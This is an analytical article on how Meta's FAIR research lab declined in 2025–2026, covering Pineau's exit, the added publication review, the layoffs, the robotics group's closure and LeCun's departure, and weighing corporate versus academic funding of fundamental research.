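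The RoboJEPA experiments included a direct comparison with a robot model of this type, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. π0.5 succeeded in 53% of the pick-and-place attempts and none of the lifting attempts. This is somewhat encouraging for JEPA's supporters, but the lifting failures may come from the training data, in which the word "lift" is rare, as RoboJEPA's researchers point out. π0.5 is also old for this field, since Physical Intelligence introduced it in April 2025.

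FutureSearch gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. That forecast may not trouble LeBrun, who told TechCrunch in July that world models complement language models and will not replace them. LeCun, his chairman, usually makes bolder claims.

Companies with language models probably have the better chance of building household robots first, because they have more data and money, and their robots understand instructions. Industrial control is more open, because neither chatbots nor video generators have an obvious advantage in predicting the readings of thousands of sensors. LeCun's plan to start there therefore makes commercial sense. But the experiments he and his colleagues have published involve video, simulated tasks and robot arms, and they have not yet shown a JEPA running a jet engine or a chemical plant.

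## What happened to FAIR

In April 2025 LeCun and Meta both said that FAIR would concentrate on advanced machine intelligence (AMI), which later became the name of LeCun's company. Over the next seven months, Wang gave FAIR the role of supplying ideas to TBD Lab, and Meta added a further review of FAIR's papers and laid off some of its researchers. Meta had already changed the laboratory's purpose when LeCun announced that he was leaving. With his departure, FAIR lost its best-known defender and some of the people who had built V-JEPA 2.

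### Pineau's resignation and the "slow death"

Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, announced on 1 April 2025 that she would leave Meta at the end of May, after eight years there. Fortune quotes her as saying that "it is time to create space for others to pursue the work". Meta released Llama 4, which GenAI had built without her, four days after her announcement. The model's bad reception can't have been her reason for leaving, since she had already resigned.

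The following week, Goldman published the views of seven former Meta employees. One said FAIR had been "dying a slow death", and others who had worked there largely agreed. They said Meta had steadily moved resources from open-ended research to GenAI's products since putting FAIR and GenAI under one executive in January 2024. At least eight top researchers had left within a year.

FAIR still had about 1,000 employees, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman cites, but her sources mourned the loss of its old way of working. One of them, who left in 2021, thought the same was happening at Google and Microsoft, where "more and more people are being forced to move into generative AI".

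The former employees also complained that FAIR got less computing power than the teams working on generative AI. Meta said it does not comment on how it allocates computing power. The claim is probably true, but it doesn't show much by itself, because training a large language model takes so many chips that GenAI would have needed more than FAIR even if Meta had treated both generously. Some of the people Goldman quotes had also been gone for two years or longer, so they are better witnesses to what FAIR used to be like than to 2025, which they presumably heard about from friends who were still there.

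"This is most definitely not the death of FAIR," LeCun told Goldman by email. He called it "more like a new beginning", in which the laboratory would return to the long-term goal of AMI, and said a separate product group made this possible. Meta's statement was similar but added that FAIR's long-term research would ultimately help the company build its best products.

In April 2025, LeCun described the GenAI organisation as an advantage for FAIR, because it handled products and left FAIR alone. In the interview published in January 2026, he complained that GenAI had ignored FAIR's ideas during the same period. Both accounts can be true, since a lab that is left alone is also easy to ignore. But former employees had already said publicly that FAIR was being sidelined, and LeCun had replied in public that they were wrong.

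LeCun had a stake in how FAIR was seen in April, because he was leading it temporarily while Meta looked for Pineau's successor. This seems to have been the first time he had led it since 2018. Telling a reporter that the laboratory was dying would probably have made it hard for him to hire anyone. He may also have meant what he said, since Zuckerberg had not yet hired Wang or created TBD Lab, and a laboratory devoted to AMI was exactly what LeCun wanted.

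### Robert Fergus takes over

In May 2025 Meta made Robert Fergus head of FAIR. According to TipRanks' *Meta chooses Fergus to lead AI research lab, Bloomberg reports*, he had helped to start FAIR, then worked at Google's parent company, and had returned to Meta before his promotion. LeCun, Pineau and Chris Cox had run the search, so LeCun probably had a say in the choice, unlike Wang, who joined Meta in June.

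Fergus, a former research director at Google DeepMind, had to revive a laboratory that had lost many of its people. TechCrunch's *Meta taps former Google DeepMind director to lead its AI research lab* reports that some had left for start-ups and others for GenAI. Those who moved to GenAI still worked for Meta, so not everyone who left FAIR left the company. When Cox reorganised the product teams later in May, Axios reported that FAIR would stay separate, although one of its teams moved out.

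FAIR began the summer under Fergus, a new head who knew the lab well. It had a long-term goal that LeCun had chosen and a promise from Meta that its strategy would not change. Fergus remained head, but his job changed in August, when Wang told FAIR's staff that they were an "innovation engine" for the rest of the division.

### An extra review for papers

That autumn, The Information reported that FAIR's research would need an additional review before publication. Two people told its reporters about the policy, and six described the staff's reaction. Some staff saw it as a restriction on a freedom they had always had. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and to spend less time sharing its research outside the company, where competitors could use it.

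Two of The Information's sources said the change upset LeCun so much that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should quit as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* adds that he was partly reacting to Shengjia Zhao's appointment as chief scientist of the whole division. The German news site heise online wrote that he had considered leaving Meta, but The Information had reported only that he might give up his post at FAIR.

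In heise online's *FAIR*, a Meta spokesperson calls research one of the main pillars of Meta Superintelligence Labs and denies that the company has prevented researchers from publishing. This is compatible with The Information's report, because a review can delay papers or discourage people from writing them without blocking any. Nobody has publicly named a paper that Meta stopped. LeCun published *LeJEPA* in November, while still a Meta employee.

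LeCun seems not to have publicly given publishing restrictions as a reason for leaving until June 2026. But people who knew him described this grievance in the autumn of 2025, before he had announced that he was leaving, so he probably didn't invent it in hindsight. If they were right, he understated the problem in June when he spoke of talk about restrictions, because Meta had by then had an actual policy for months.

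Meta's worry about competitors was reasonable. DeepSeek, for example, had taken its method for predicting several tokens at once from a FAIR paper. But GenAI could have used the method too, and had easier access to its inventors. Delaying a paper slows competitors a little, but it gives Meta an advantage only if its own engineers use the idea in the meantime. LeCun's complaint about GenAI and Wang's plan to put FAIR's ideas into TBD Lab's models both concern getting Meta to use FAIR's research, which is a more basic problem than the one the review addresses.

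### The October 2025 cuts

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025), the cuts affected FAIR, the AI product teams and the infrastructure teams, but not TBD Lab. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) notes that TBD Lab included many of the company's highly paid recent hires. The Associated Press's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reports that Meta confirmed the figure the same day.

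Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up* repeats a CNBC count of about 3,000 people remaining in the division, which means Meta had cut roughly one job in six. Meta did not publish a breakdown by team, so it isn't clear how many of the lost jobs were at FAIR.

Wang explained the decision in a memo to employees, writing that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" and each person would have more responsibility and influence. Axios reports that Meta had concluded its older AI groups were too bureaucratic, and that Zuckerberg had worried for months that they were not producing breakthroughs or better models.

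Bureaucracy is a more plausible complaint about teams that have to agree on the design of one very large model than about FAIR, whose former researchers remember needing only one conversation with a manager to start a project. Meta had also created much of the bureaucracy itself, by reorganising its AI work four times in six months and, that same autumn, requiring FAIR's researchers to get further approval for their papers.

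Meta was changing the kind of AI work it funded more than the amount. Wang called the people being cut "a talented group of individuals" and said that other parts of the company needed their skills. Meta expected most of them to find another position internally, so some of the 600 may never have left. TBD Lab kept hiring, and had just recruited Ananya Kumar, a research scientist at OpenAI.

The best-known researcher to lose his job was Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR. Meta offered 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service, minus the notice period. Tian told the Chinese news site The Paper that he had received the equivalent of eight months' salary, which implies at least nine years at the company. According to SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*, some well-known researchers who posted about their dismissal on X quickly attracted job offers. Some employees'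 official last day was 21 November, though they had already lost access to Meta's internal systems. LeCun announced his own departure on 19 November.

### The robotics group

Meta also closed FAIR's robotics group sometime before January 2026. This was the one decision LeCun singled out when MIT Technology Review asked him about Zuckerberg's leadership. In the same interview, he argued that companies showing off dancing or kung-fu robots plan every movement in advance, and that "absolutely nobody" knows how to make such robots clever enough to be useful. If true, this means that building useful robots still requires research.

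Meta now seems to accept at least part of LeCun's view. On 1 May 2026 it completed its purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence, a start-up that develops AI models for robots. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026), Meta praised the start-up's work on robots that can "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors". Predicting what people will do is very close to what LeCun wants from a world model. The founders, Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs with their team.

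The purchase doesn't entirely prove LeCun right. Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup* (2026) reports that the new team will work with Meta Robotics Studio, which Meta set up in 2025 to develop humanoid robot technology. Meta was therefore already interested in robots, and may simply have wanted its robotics researchers next to the people building the hardware. Meta did not disclose the price, so outsiders can't tell whether keeping the old group would have been cheaper. Still, Meta was buying expertise in robot learning within months of LeCun's complaint, and it must have lost some time by breaking up a team that already had that expertise.

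### FAIR without LeCun

Meta does not appear to have named another chief AI scientist. LeCun told colleagues in a memo on 19 November 2025 that he was leaving. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) said he "runs a research lab", although Fergus had been running it since May. Zhao and Wang had taken over the strategic part of LeCun's job months before he resigned, so Meta had no obvious need to replace him.

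In June 2026, Fergus was still head of FAIR, and the lab was still gaining senior researchers. That month Meta hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that makes security tools for companies using AI, along with other members of its team. One founder, Sanmi Koyejo, joined FAIR. The other two, Dawn Song and Bo Li, went to work for Nat Friedman, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026).

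Song is Meta's vice-president of AI research, but she did not take over FAIR and her job does not involve it. Readers could easily assume otherwise, because Pineau had almost the same title when she ran the laboratory, and a South China Morning Post headline called Song Meta's "new AI research chief".

Song is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who specializes in AI security. In *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone* (Chow, 2026), she says that the next frontier is agents that can do "economically valuable" work in many fields and help people do their jobs better. Her centre at Berkeley had just introduced Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of more than 1,500 such tasks from 55 industries. LeCun, by contrast, prefers to measure AI against a house cat, which moves around the physical world much better than any robot.

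Song gave the interview a few days before she joined Meta, so her remarks shouldn't be read as the company's research plan. She wrote on X that her role would be to help shape Meta's work on safety and security. In an internal announcement, Meta gave the same reason for hiring the Virtue AI team, saying that it was building more capable agents and putting AI products in front of billions of people. This research is useful, and Meta would be irresponsible not to do it, but it is research on the systems Meta already intends to sell.

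Since LeCun left, there have been no reports of Meta merging FAIR into another group or making cuts aimed specifically at the laboratory. However, Meta hasn't published FAIR's headcount, and the laboratory could shrink a good deal through resignations without outsiders noticing. Some researchers resigned to follow LeCun to AMI Labs.

Evidence about its publications is also patchy. In July 2026 Meta was still promoting two families of image models, SAM and DINO, under the heading "Open Source". SAM picks out the objects in a picture, and DINO learns from unlabelled images. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* describes how the University of Pittsburgh uses them in robots that assist people with disabilities. This confirms that outsiders can still build on research of the kind FAIR used to give away. But the first versions of both models came out years before LeCun left, so the article tells us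 little about what FAIR has discovered since. The open language models that Meta released in August and October 2026 were part of the Muse family, not FAIR projects.

### Should a company pay for this kind of research?

Erik Meijer, an engineer and researcher whose team Meta laid off in 2022, told Goldman he had never been a fan of research divisions inside companies like Meta, and said it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He thinks companies that want fundamental research should give universities money "with no strings attached", and that their own laboratories should work closely with product teams so that each learns from the other.

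William Falcon, who founded Lightning AI after his time at FAIR, was more nostalgic. He called the laboratory's freest years a "honeymoon period" and the return to building products a "natural evolution". He argued only that nobody should be surprised the freedom didn't last, whereas Meijer argued that Meta should never have set up the laboratory.

LeCun unintentionally gave Meijer some support in his MIT Technology Review interview. He pointed out that the attention technique used in language models came from the University of Montreal, and said that the most exciting work on world models was also coming from universities. If so, Meta could close FAIR, fund a few dozen professors and read their papers. LeCun's answer is that universities need much more computing power, and that progress will slow as large companies become more secretive. His own projects vary in the resources they need.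 A university could have trained a small system like LeWorldModel without help, but few could easily have collected a million hours of video, trained V-JEPA 2 on it and then tested it on robots in two laboratories.

The opposing argument is that Meta has given up its means of finding the next method. All the leading companies know how to train a language model, so that knowledge gives none of them much of an advantage. A company could gain a large advantage by being first with the next method, but nobody can predict what it will be. The sensible response is to let some good researchers follow their own ideas and accept that most of those ideas will fail. If the same researchers work on TBD Lab's models instead, they will only find ways to improve those models.

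FAIR's failure to protect Meta last time weakens this argument. The lab was large, free and well funded in the years before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT still took Meta by surprise. FAIR did respond quickly with Llama, which shows the value of having people who understand a new technology when it arrives. But Meta lost most of the researchers who created Llama within months, and in 2025 it spent billions of dollars recruiting researchers from its competitors. Exploratory research is of limited use to a company that can't act on the results or keep the people who produced them.

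Meta's success since then somewhat supports Meijer's view. It built a competitive language model by hiring experienced people and concentrating on one aim, without waiting for FAIR to discover anything. Whether that will work again depends on how quickly new methods spread. Meta released its first reasoning model embarrassingly late, about a year and a half after OpenAI previewed one, but was nearly level with the leaders within another five months.

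Copying a competitor's new method could go worse next time if the competitor keeps it secret. Meta has become more careful about publishing FAIR's papers because they help competitors, and competitors could hold back their own papers for the same reason. The less these companies publish, the riskier it is for any of them to rely on copying. A company that has stopped exploring also has fewer people who can recognise a good idea in somebody else's paper or work out how to reproduce it from a few hints.

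One former FAIR researcher told Goldman in April 2025 that this was part of a cycle. Companies were exploiting what they knew, he said, but exploration would "come back very soon", which was why they kept their blue-sky teams. He was right that investors would soon fund exploration, and they have since put more than a billion dollars into AMI Labs. But Meta's October cuts, six months after he spoke, moved it away from exploration, and there is little sign yet of a return.

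### Bell Labs and Google Brain

LeCun had been through something similar at Bell Labs, where he built his cheque-reading system. The laboratory belonged to the American telephone company AT&T, and its scientists invented the transistor and much of the mathematics of communication. Because AT&T had a monopoly for most of the laboratory's history, it could plan decades ahead. AT&T lost the monopoly in 1984 and split itself up again in the 1990s, and its successors cut back on research that might take twenty years to pay off.

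Meta was planning to spend well over $100 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, and could have funded FAIR at its old size for a tiny fraction of that. Because Zuckerberg did not have to shrink FAIR to pay for language models, his decision to concentrate on them is easier to criticise than AT&T's, and also easier to reverse.

Bell Labs also only partly supports the case for leaving scientists alone. Most of its staff were engineers who developed equipment for the telephone network. The famous researchers worked in the same organisation, so they could find people nearby who knew how to manufacture an invention and had a use for it. This is a little like the arrangement Meijer recommends, and like what Wang says he wants from FAIR and TBD Lab. The difference is that AT&T was prepared to wait longer for results.

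More recently, in 2017, Google researchers, many of them at the Google Brain laboratory, published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its other large AI laboratory, and Goldman writes that the combined lab focuses more on the Gemini models than on fundamental research.

Google went further than Meta by merging Brain with DeepMind, while FAIR still exists. Yet the merger seems to have done less damage to Google's reputation among scientists. Google put the new organisation under Demis Hassabis, a researcher who had founded DeepMind, whereas FAIR's staff had to answer to a newcomer from outside the field, and the most important work went to a separate group with its own badges. Google DeepMind also still has people who publish their doubts about language models, such as Tom Zahavy,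 while LeCun, the most prominent person to do so at Meta, has left.
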